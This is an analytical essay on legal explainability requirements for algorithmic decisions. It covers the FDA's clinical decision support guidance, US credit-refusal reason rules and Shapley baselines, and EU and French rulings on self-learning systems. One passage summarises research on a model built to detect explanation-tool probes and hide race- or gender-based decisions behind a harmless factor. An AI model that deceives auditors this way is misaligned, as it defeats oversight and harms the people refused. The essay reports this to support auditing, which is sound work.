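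The software must work from medical information, meaning the kind that clinicians use in caring for a patient, such as symptoms, test results and practice guidelines. A radiologist's written report qualifies, but the X-ray itself does not. The pneumonia models would probably meet this requirement, since people had already turned the X-rays into yes-or-no findings.

The software must give recommendations that support a health professional's decision. Software that advises patients does not meet this criterion. In the FDA's view, software that gives a single specific diagnosis or treatment instead of options does not meet it either.

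The software must enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on them. Because this condition concerns the developer's intention, a product could satisfy the wording even if clinicians accepted every recommendation without looking at the basis.

Software that reads scans is always a device, however good its explanations are. The exemption therefore excludes much of the work deep networks do best. The review condition determines exemption only for products that meet the other three conditions.

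### What counts as a reviewable basis

The FDA (2022) recommended that developers disclose four things, in the software or its labelling:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the inputs, with instructions on how to obtain them and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, covering its logic or methods, its data and the results of clinical studies
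- relevant information about the individual patient, including anything unknown, such as missing or corrupted values

None of this requires an interpretable model. Brendan O'Leary of the FDA said in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), an agency webinar on the guidance, that even deep neural networks could meet the conditions. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a town hall for industry, the FDA similarly said that a product built on a language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables a clinician to review the basis for its recommendations.

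In one example, the FDA classes a program as a device because its developer doesn't disclose enough for a clinician to check the basis of its recommendations. The program takes information from a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It meets the other three conditions, and the clinician has enough time. But the clinician can't tell which items in the record the program considered, whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate, or which variables mattered most to the recommendation.

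The developer could apparently fix all three problems by improving the labelling and displaying more information, without changing the model. If the model is opaque, the list of important variables would usually have to be a post-hoc explanation, and the FDA sets no test of whether such an explanation matches how the model produced its output.

A doctor could review a basis that satisfies the FDA and still miss a fault like the asthma rule. The Pittsburgh developers could have truthfully disclosed their inputs, data sources and error rates without revealing it. A list of the main variables for each patient might have exposed it, provided that the list included asthma and made clear whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk.

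The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether clinicians can review the basis, but there is no pass mark. When someone at the 2026 town hall asked what kind of testing would demonstrate this, the agency's Aneesh Deoras said it had no specific recommendations.

### The revision of January 2026

The FDA issued revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that the 2022 version imposed conditions that arguably had no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA did not seek public comment on the revision, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

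The biggest change is in how the FDA treats software that gives a single answer. In 2022 the agency held that a risk score for a specific disease was a specific diagnostic output, and so not a recommendation. Under that reading, all the pneumonia models would probably have been devices, whether or not they were readable. The agency still thinks that a single output fails the condition, which legally makes the software a device, but it no longer intends to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

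The FDA also now considers time pressure only under the review condition. In 2022, software for time-critical decisions failed both that condition and the recommendation condition. The FDA is concerned about *automation bias*, the tendency of people to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because no prompt appeared. The FDA reasons that urgency increases this bias because the clinician has too little time to consider other information. The only source it cites for this is a 2004 aerospace conference paper.

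In 2022 the FDA also warned that people may be more likely to accept a single answer uncritically than a list of options. The new version omits this warning, which fits the more lenient policy on single outputs, but the FDA offers no evidence that the warning was wrong.

The FDA slightly loosened the disclosure list. Developers once had to summarise the software's "logic or methods", but the FDA now asks for the "general approach", which *could* include the logic or methods. It also advises them to put the information most relevant to the decision first, to avoid information overload. FDA staff said at the town hall that the recommendations had not fundamentally changed. But the change in wording could help developers of deep networks, because a general approach is much easier to describe than a network's logic.

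### A dosing calculator and a sepsis alarm

Suppose one company sells a calculator that takes a patient's weight and latest kidney test result, applies a published guideline and suggests an antibiotic dose for a doctor to consider. Another sells a deep network that analyses hourly heart rate and blood oxygen measurements and sounds an alarm when it predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

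| Condition | Dosing calculator | Sepsis network |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Passes, because one test result is not a pattern | Fails, because hourly measurements form a pattern |
| Medical information | Passes | Fails, for the same reason |
| Recommendations to a professional | Passes if it offers options, fails if it gives one dose | Fails, because the alarm is a specific diagnostic output |
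| Independent review | Passes if it shows the inputs, the formula and the guideline | Fails, because the doctor has too little time |
| Likely route | Exempt, or a device that the FDA leaves alone | Device under FDA oversight |

The FDA gives no example identical to this calculator, but the result is fairly clear. If only one dose is appropriate, the 2026 policy covers the calculator. Even in 2022, FDA staff said the agency did not enforce device requirements for simple calculations that clinicians routinely use. This leniency seems reasonable, since a doctor who doubts the dose can redo the arithmetic.

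The sepsis network fails every condition, and replacing it with a one-page scorecard would not earn the exemption. The FDA's examples of devices include a scoring algorithm that uses a radiologist's report to indicate whether a suspected stroke patient should get a particular drug. A doctor could probably follow every step of such an algorithm, but not while the patient needs urgent treatment. An interpretable model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the exemption.

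A developer might try to avoid this by making the prediction less urgent. At the 2022 webinar, Mark Sendak of Duke asked about lengthening an algorithm's prediction window until the clinician had time to read the relevant literature. O'Leary answered that the FDA had no single cut-off for what is time-critical. In the 2026 guidance, software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours fails the review condition, but Deoras added that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours does. Earlier warnings help patients if they are equally accurate. If accuracy falls as the window grows, the rule gives the developer an incentive to sell a less accurate predictor.

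### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

For exempt software, the clinician's check replaces the FDA's. Researchers have tested how well people do such checks by giving them a model that is sometimes wrong.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, included models with a deliberate systematic bias. According to The Hospitalist, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure between April 2022 and January 2023, and had to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to receive predictions alone.

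Standard AI predictions with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points above their baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not mitigate the harm, even though the clinicians had no real patient waiting. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations had highlighted that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

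The two figures imply that the AI would lower average accuracy if more than roughly 28% of cases came with biased advice, the share q at which 11.3q equals 4.4(1 − q). Below that share, clinicians would still be more accurate on average with the AI than without it, but mainly because it was usually right.

This was a survey, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients. It also concerned software that analyses images, which can't qualify for the exemption. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) tested more directly whether people can check a model by reading it, though its experiments were not medical. Its 3,800 participants saw predictions from functionally identical models that differed only in the number of input features and in whether participants could see how the model worked.

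Participants who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. Transparency also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Asking people to predict a model's next output is therefore a poor test of the review condition. A more relevant test would mix wrong recommendations with right ones and count how many of each the clinicians accept. The results also give some support to the FDA's advice on information overload, although they don't show that a better-organised display would solve the problem.

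These findings do little to weaken Caruana's case for readable models, because that case depends on experts reviewing the whole model before anyone uses it. A doctor checking one recommendation during a shift has a different task and much less time.

Some studies have found more favourable results for explanations. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the study included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Accuracy would also have risen if the explanations had merely made people more willing to agree with the AI.

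The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found a low risk of bias in only eight studies, about 16% of the total. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions. Adding the heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

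A language model can explain its output in prose instead of with a heat map or a visible model structure. Clinicians may check prose explanations more carefully or find them more persuasive, but the results above do not show which.

They do weaken the case for exempting software from FDA review on the grounds that a clinician can check its basis. The validation results on the FDA's disclosure list may protect patients more than an explanation of each recommendation, because a hospital can use them to reject an inaccurate product before any clinician relies on it. For exempt software, however, the hospital must judge those results without prior FDA review.

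### Review after the decision

A defender of the rule can reply that a reviewable basis is useful for more than catching errors at the bedside. A patient who received an overdose may want to contest the decision, and would need to know which kidney result the calculator used and which edition of the guideline it applied. Investigators can also find patterns that a clinician would miss in a single case. If a hospital collected the heat maps of fifty misdiagnosed patients over 80 and most of the maps highlighted bone, investigators would easily notice the fault.

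This is a good reason to produce explanations, but the exemption is poorly suited to that purpose. Its review condition is meant to inform the professional, not the patient. The FDA's recommended disclosures don't include keeping a record of what the software displayed in a particular case, so an investigator might have only the general labelling. The argument also applies to devices. A doctor may have no time to review the basis of a sepsis alarm when it sounds, but an investigator with good records could do so the following week.

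## Credit refusals in the United States: reasons that must be specific and true

American credit law requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the ban to race, religion, age and other characteristics, and added the duty to explain refusals. Since 2011 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has been responsible for most of the detailed rules, known as Regulation B.

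The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. Once a lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them.

### What the applicant must learn

The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The official interpretation of the rule, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and that the lender may not omit any principal reason. It doesn't require a fixed number of reasons, but says that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

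A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. If its model used the age of the applicant's car, and this was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must name the car's age even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. In Sheh and Monteath's terms, the explanation must show which attributes mattered but need not show how.

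The reasons must also come from the stage of the process that the applicant failed. If someone passes the automated scoring but a loan officer then turns them down, the lender has to give the officer's reasons.

Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their refusals. It also wanted applicants to learn how to improve their credit and to be able to correct mistakes in their records. The explanation that best serves one of these purposes may not best serve the others, as the examples below show.

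### From a duty to explain to an exclusion rule

Regulation B does not prohibit any type of model. However, the CFPB explained in Circular 2022-03, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. A lender cannot defend a violation by saying that it does not understand its own model.

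This rule excludes any model whose refusals the lender cannot accurately explain, however accurate the model's predictions are. It applies to every type of model, so a neural network is acceptable if the lender can extract accurate reasons from it. But the CFPB observed in an endnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

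The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives general reasons for all the withdrawals. The Bureau now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, it was cutting back enforcement, and it saw no strong reason for anyone to have relied on guidance that was generally non-binding. The Bureau did not argue that this circular had misread the law, and it described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

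The statute, the regulation and the official interpretation of the notice duty all remain. The exclusion rule follows from them without the circular, because a lender that refuses an applicant and cannot state the true reasons breaks the regulation, whichever model it used. The main change is that the CFPB is less likely to act. Other federal regulators and the states also supervise lenders, and the court decisions that the circular cited came from consumer lawsuits.

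### One refusal, explained from a scorecard

Suppose an applicant has one recent late payment, has used 80% of her credit limit and has had credit for only two years. The lender's scorecard gives her 75 points, and the pass mark is 120.

The CFPB's interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which she fell furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or those on which she fell furthest below the average of all applicants. With invented averages, the calculation looks like this:

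| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 30 | 52 | 22 | 54 | 24 |
| Use of credit limit | 25 | 41 | 16 | 50 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 29 | 9 | 33 | 13 |
| Total | 75 | 122 | 47 | 137 | 62 |

Her payment record is the leading reason by the first method, and her use of credit by the second. Both answers are lawful, and a lender that gives two reasons will name the same two with either method. Anyone who has the scorecard, her application and the averages can check the subtraction.

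### The same refusal, explained from an opaque model

Now suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with an opaque model that produces a risk score, and refuses anyone who scores above 2. Nobody at the bank can read the model, but it happens to compute the following:

> risk = 1.5 for a late payment + 1.0 for high use of credit + 2.0 if both occur together + 1.2 for a short history

The applicant scores 5.7. The 2.0 is difficult to assign because it comes from the late payment and the high use of credit together. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to divide it. They adapted the *Shapley value*, a 1953 formula for sharing the gains of a cooperative game among its players.

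The lender first picks a baseline, the record of a real or invented applicant it would approve. It then replaces the entries in this record one at a time with those of the refused applicant, and notes how far each replacement moves the score. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each entry's effects. If the baseline applicant has a clean record, the late payment adds 1.5 when it goes in before the high use of credit and 3.5 when it goes in afterwards. Each happens in half of the orders, so the late payment's contribution is 2.5. The contributions always add up to the difference between the two applicants' scores.

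Here are the results for three baselines, all of whom the model would approve:

| Baseline applicant | Baseline's score | Late payment | High use of credit | Short history | Top two reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record | 0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | Late payment, high use |
| One late payment, otherwise clean | 1.5 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | High use, short history |
| High use, otherwise clean | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0 | 1.2 | Late payment, short history |

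The late payment is the biggest reason in two rows and contributes nothing in the other, where the baseline applicant also has a late payment. The figures are exact, and each row correctly describes how the refused applicant differs from a particular approved one. Validating the arithmetic, as the circular's endnote would require, therefore does not settle which reasons to send.

In an additive model without interactions, the order of replacement makes no difference, and the lender only has to subtract one curve value from another. But the lender still needs a baseline, as it did with the scorecard.

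### Choosing the baseline

In their own demonstration, Nair and colleagues used as a baseline an artificial applicant at a favorable level, the 75th percentile, on every factor. The model gave this baseline a 1.6% chance of default and one of the refused applicants a 29.4% chance, just above the bank's limit of 25%. The explanation had to account for the whole distance between the two, although only about 7% of it, measured in log-odds, lay beyond the limit.

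Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a baseline close to the limit. A refusal notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and she will want to know where she fell short of qualifying. One of the CFPB's two methods also uses applicants who just passed as the baseline. These are good arguments, but they don't settle which baseline to use, because the last two in the table are fairly close to the limit of 2 and give opposite leading reasons for the refusal.

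Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) examined how often this happens in a simulation reported in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. (Agus Sudjianto was also one of the Wells Fargo researchers.) They trained tree ensembles on artificial credit records and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs, comparing each refused applicant with 50 others who had narrowly passed. When they switched from 50 chosen at random to the 50 most similar to the applicant, the leading reason changed for 32% of the refusals. Replacing the trained model with the true formula for default, which they had written themselves, changed it for only about 7%.

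In the most pronounced case of its kind, an applicant had a serious recent delinquency and had used 53% of his credit limit. In a comparison with the random group, his delinquency accounted for more than the entire gap in scores, while his credit use slightly helped him. Everyone in the more similar group had also been late with a payment, but they had used only 27% of their limits on average, so his credit use became the main reason.

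The 32% figure comes from simulated borrowers and may be quite different at a real bank. Still, the result suggests a lender could greatly improve its model without making its notices much more consistent. It would do better to decide in advance how to choose baselines and record that method, so that nobody can pick whichever baseline gives the most convenient reasons in a particular case.

### Did the stated reasons move the score?

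The property that the law seems to require is that the stated reasons are those that moved the score. Write s for the risk score, x for the applicant and b for the baseline. Let R be the set of k factors that the lender names, and let x[R←b] be the applicant's record with those factors replaced by the baseline's. One version of the property is:

> for every set T of k factors: s(x[R←b]) ≤ s(x[T←b])

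In words, replacing the named factors lowers the risk at least as much as replacing any other k factors would. An auditor can test this by running the model on altered records. With 20 factors and four reasons, a computer can easily try all 4,845 possible sets. If any set lowers the risk more than R does, the notice fails.

The first notice in the table fails this test. It lists the late payment and the high use of credit, but replacing both with the clean baseline's entries leaves a score of 1.2. Replacing the late payment and the short history instead leaves only 1.0, because removing the late payment already removes the joint penalty.

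A different test reverses the result and favors the Shapley notice. The auditor can keep only the factors a notice names, set everything else to the baseline's values, and see how much of the risk remains. The late payment and high use of credit, which the Shapley notice names, together produce a score of 4.5, while the late payment and short history produce 2.7.

Researchers call the removal test *comprehensiveness* and the retention test *sufficiency*. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also conflict with a third common test, which checks whether the contributions predict how the score changes. In their view, "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone decides what the explanation is meant to show about the model, and the conflicts don't mean that some of the tests are faulty. A list of reasons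 could mean that these factors were enough to cause the refusal, or that the applicant would have done better without them.

For refusal notices, they show that the choice affects what an applicant can do. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the risk together but nothing separately, while late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method gives each of the first two factors 2, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the credit applications. But correcting the credit use alone would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the high use was a mistake in the applicant's credit file, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

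Ranking factors by what each would change alone does not always work. If a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of method open. Since one purpose of the notice is to let people correct errors, a lender that uses Shapley values could reasonably run the single-factor test as well and review any notice that omits a factor with a large effect.

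Under a weaker but less controversial test, a lender's stated reason is false if changing that factor never changes the score, whatever values the other factors take. This test suits an exclusion rule because it doesn't depend on a baseline or on how a joint effect is divided among factors. A single change to the factor that moves the score shows that the model uses it, but not that it was a principal reason.

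### Explanation tools under test

Many lenders and software companies use general-purpose explanation tools. LIME creates many slightly altered copies of an applicant's record, runs them through the opaque model, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model is an approximation of the kind the circular's endnote described. Nair and colleagues consider LIME unsuitable for refusals when the refused and approved applicants are far apart, because a linear model fitted near one may be badly wrong near the other. SHAP, which uses Shapley values, usually compares the applicant with a population average that includes people the lender would refuse.

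These tools often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2024) found this when it compared six explanation methods on four real datasets. The data scientists it studied had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations.

The most relevant evaluation for lenders is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness: Insights from Consumer Lending* (2023), by the research organisation FinRegLab with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford. They tested commercial and open-source explainability tools on credit models of varying complexity. Some of the tools reliably identified factors that drove refusals, even for complex models, which is evidence against excluding all opaque models from lending. But no tool was best for every model and purpose, so lenders have to test a tool on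 their own models rather than rely on its general reputation.

Such tests assume that the lender is honest. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. Both tools query the model with artificial records, which often look unlike real people's, for example because they combine a very low income with a very large mortgage. The researchers built a model that detected such records and used a harmless factor to decide them, while basing its decisions about real people on race or gender. Because the tools mostly received decisions based on the harmless factor, they could report it as the main reason.

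Congress expected explanations to discourage discrimination, and this attack defeats that purpose. The baseline method may be vulnerable in the same way, since it also mixes the records of two people. To guard against the attack, an auditor needs access to the model as well as its explanations, and should compare the model's decisions on real applicants who differ in race but have similar finances.

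### Monotonicity as a second property

A flexible credit model might learn from a quirk in the data that a fourth recent application lowers the risk. An applicant refused because of "number of recent credit applications" will still assume that fewer would have been better, and she could be wrong. Nair and colleagues therefore argue that every credit model should be monotone in the factors that experts expect to work in only one direction.

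They tried this on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers with ten factors, six of which they required to be monotone. The training procedure penalises a neural network for violations, checks whether any remain, and increases the penalty until there are none. The constrained network scored an AUC of 0.797 on test data, compared with 0.787 for an unconstrained one, although the unconstrained network had done slightly better on the training data. The difference is small and comes from a single simulated dataset with 5,000 test cases. The result shows that the constraint doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but a bank would have to check this on data from its own customers.

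The constraint also makes the reasons more sensible. If the refused applicant has more late payments than the baseline applicant, the difference can never count in her favor under a monotone model, because replacing her number with the baseline's can't worsen her score. However, monotonicity doesn't determine which reason is largest: the opaque model in the worked example is monotone in all three factors, and its leading reason still depended on the baseline.

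The experts' expectation is sometimes wrong for part of the population. The refused applicant in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation had a credit history of more than 24 years, but compared with the random group, the length of his history counted against him. They had designed their artificial population so that, among people who used a lot of their credit, those with shorter histories were less risky. A monotonicity constraint would have prevented this baffling reason, but would probably have made the model somewhat less accurate. That may well be worthwhile for a lender that has to explain its refusals.

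Nair and colleagues also want predicted risk to change smoothly with factors such as income. They object to tree ensembles, and to scorecards that put people into bands, because two nearly identical applicants can fall on different sides of a step and get very different scores. This argument is less convincing because it would count against scorecards, the easiest models to explain, and because any lender with a pass mark must treat two nearly identical applicants differently if they fall on opposite sides of it.

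### The bank's own validators

Banks also need to explain their models to their validators, who check whether a model's design is sound and whether its predictions come true. Validators need to understand the whole model to do this, whereas an applicant needs to understand only one decision.

On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve issued the new version as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into numerical estimates. Simple arithmetic and rule-based software without such a theory don't count. The definition therefore covers a neural network that estimates the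 chance of default, but not a handwritten rule to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income.

The guidance covers development, testing, validation and monitoring, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for not following it. A validator may still count opacity against a model, but opacity is at most one factor among others, and the bank decides how much weight to give it.

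The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because the regulators consider them new and rapidly changing. The regulators said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including these systems. The exclusion does not restrict banks from using them. A bank that used a language model to refuse loans would have no federal model risk guidance written for that system, but it would still owe every refused applicant specific and accurate reasons.

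The European Central Bank is stricter about the models that large banks in the euro area use to calculate how much capital they must hold. In its guide to internal models, revised in July 2025, it expects machine-learning models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. Banks need supervisory permission to use such models, so they can't easily ignore these expectations. A bank should therefore choose a simple model over a complex one that predicts defaults no better, much as Rudin proposed for high-stakes decisions. But the guide doesn't give refused applicants a right to reasons, so a model could satisfy the European supervisor and still fail to meet the American notice rule.

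### Choosing among equally accurate models

Models with the same overall accuracy can make errors on different people, as the pneumonia data showed. Suppose a lender has two models that predict default equally well and each approve 70% of white applicants, but one approves 50% of Black applicants and the other 60%.

Until 2026, Regulation B gave lenders a legal reason to prefer the second model. It recognised an "effects test", which let people challenge a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group without adequate justification. Lawyers call this kind of harm *disparate impact*, as opposed to *disparate treatment*, which means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race. A lender that knew of an equally accurate model with a smaller gap would have struggled to justify using the other one.

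On 21 July 2026, a new CFPB rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed the effects test and added a statement that ECOA does not recognise it. The CFPB mainly argues that ECOA has no wording that refers to the effects of an action, unlike other laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims. The effects test was based on congressional reports from the 1970s. The CFPB also worries that lenders who fear disparate-impact claims will consider race and other prohibited characteristics when designing their policies.

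Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Critics read the Act's text and history differently, and many argued that a test of effects becomes more important as lenders adopt AI. This argument is strong for opaque models, because a model can disadvantage a group through a combination of ordinary factors without anyone intending it. A ban on disparate treatment may not cover such a case.

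The Supreme Court has not decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, so a court could still disagree with the CFPB. The Court has allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. For credit cards and car loans, Regulation B no longer gives a lender a reason to choose the model with the smaller gap between groups, so fairness becomes a weighted criterion that the lender may adopt or ignore. A lender that wants to adopt it may hesitate, because measuring the gap requires knowing or estimating each applicant's race. Some commenters asked the CFPB to clarify whether lenders may legally use such estimates to check their own compliance.

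The duty to give reasons is unchanged, but it can't replace the effects test. With either model, the lender could send every refused applicant a completely accurate notice, and no single notice would show that the lender could have approved another 10% of its Black applicants with an equally accurate model.

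## Passenger screening and administrative decisions: European courts exclude self-learning systems

Two European courts have excluded a type of model, the kind that revises its own criteria while in use. This goes further than American credit law, which excludes a model only if the lender cannot explain its refusals. One ruling covers police units that screen air passengers, and the other covers French public authorities that let an algorithm decide on its own.

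### Criteria for finding unknown suspects

Under an EU directive of 2016, airlines send their passengers' booking details, known as *passenger name records* (PNR), to a police unit in each country. The unit's software compares them with databases of wanted people, and can also compare them with "pre-determined criteria" to find suspects the police don't yet know about. In Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), Janneke Gerards quotes the European Commission's example of passengers who paid cash for last-minute tickets on a route popular with drug traffickers. An officer has to review each match before the unit can pass it on.

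The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged Belgium's version of this scheme. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) upheld the directive but interpreted many of its provisions narrowly. Two paragraphs of the judgment, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), deal with AI.

In paragraph 194, the Court interprets the word "pre-determined" as ruling out "self-learning systems" that can change the assessment "without human intervention or review", for example by changing the criteria or their weights. Suppose a unit flags last-minute tickets paid for in cash on certain routes. If officers keep rejecting these matches, a self-learning system might give less weight to cash and start giving weight to seat choice, and so flag passengers under criteria that nobody had decided on.

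Paragraph 195 adds that it might be impossible to understand why an AI program produced a match. An officer who can't find out why the program flagged a passenger has little to review, and a supervisor checking whether the screening is lawful has the same problem. The passenger may also lose the right to an effective remedy before a court, which Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. The Court was particularly concerned about discrimination. A passenger who suspects that the program flagged her because of her religion will struggle to prove it if nobody can explain the match.

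People can lose this right without any AI. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (Biltgen, 2024) describes a 2006 judgment against Spain, which had turned away two Algerians married to Spanish citizens solely because Germany had entered alerts about them in a shared database. The computer had only looked up a name, but the alerts gave no reasons, so the refusals were as hard to contest as ones from a neural network. The CJEU held that Spain should first have checked whether the two posed a genuine threat.

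### Fully automated decisions in France

The French case began with a data protection bill that allowed public authorities to make certain decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. A group of senators objected that a self-learning algorithm could change the rules it applied, so the authority would not know the basis for its own decisions. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's Constitutional Council, reviewed the bill before it became law and upheld the provision because of the safeguards that came with it (*Décision n° 2018-765 DC*, 2018).

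The authority must define the rules and criteria in advance. It must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and, if they ask, how it broadly works. Anyone can appeal to the authority, which may not rely on the algorithm alone to decide the appeal. A judge can require the authority to disclose the algorithm's characteristics. The algorithm may not use sensitive data such as health or religion.

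Finally, the authority must have enough command of the algorithm, and of any changes to it, to explain to the person "in detail and in an intelligible form" how it was applied to them. The Conseil concluded that an authority cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

The French ban applies only when the algorithm decides alone, so an authority may still use a self-revising system to advise an official. The EU ban applies even though an officer reviews every match, because the CJEU thought self-learning technology could make that review redundant.

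### What the rulings exclude

Both rulings require criteria that are fixed before use and a person who approves any change to them. One formula can express both properties:

> for every decision d: version(d) is a version that a person approved before d

This is a safety property of a single run, so approving a version after it has made a decision does not undo the violation. An engineer can test the property by comparing a checksum of the model's parameters at each decision with the checksum of the approved version.

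However, both courts exclude systems that are *able* to revise their criteria, whether or not they have done so. Matching checksums show only that nothing has changed yet, so an engineer has to examine the software and establish that no part of it can alter the parameters without approval.

The third property is that a court can test the reasons for a decision. The CJEU requires that the judge be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. The person concerned must normally be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk.

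| System | Fixed before use | A person approves changes | A court can test the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that officers wrote | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scorecard with points learned from past cases, then frozen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neural network, trained once and frozen | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Neural network, retrained monthly with sign-off | Yes, for each version | Yes | Doubtful |
| Scorecard that adjusts its own points | No | No | Yes, if the unit keeps every version |
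| Neural network that keeps learning in use | No | No | Doubtful |

A frozen neural network easily passes the first two tests but can still fail the third, because freezing the weights doesn't make them easier to understand. Anyone can read the self-adjusting scorecard, and a court could reconstruct each decision from the stored versions, but the scorecard applies criteria that nobody approved.

The second property also leaves the quality of the approval largely unspecified. An official can read a proposed change to a scorecard and ask whether it makes sense. Retraining a network may change millions of weights, so the official can only compare the two versions' results on test cases. A signature would satisfy the formula in either case, but probably not the Conseil, which wants authorities to control their algorithms so that they can explain them.

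Both rulings allow a model to change over time, provided that people decide what to change. The directive requires police units to review their criteria regularly, and the CJEU added that units must update the criteria as circumstances change and use their experience to reduce false matches.

### Does the EU ruling ban machine learning?

Lawyers disagree about how much the CJEU prohibited. Rotenberg (2022) wrote that it "drew a red line for machine learning techniques", which he said typically rely on statistical inferences to make decisions about people. On this reading, the court prohibited models that are fixed after training as well as those that keep learning in use.

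Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, argues that the judgment prohibits systems that can change their criteria without human intervention or review, and systems too opaque for an effective remedy, but not self-learning algorithms as such. He accepts that these two prohibitions may cover most of the AI software available in 2022. But some training methods involve people throughout, and future systems might give satisfactory reasons for their output. He worries that security agencies could therefore get around the prohibitions by choosing the right system.

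Gerards takes a position between the two. She calls paragraph 194 "rather ambiguous" and thinks it allows machine learning only under very strict conditions. In a later Verfassungsblog article, *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula call the exact scope of the prohibition debatable.

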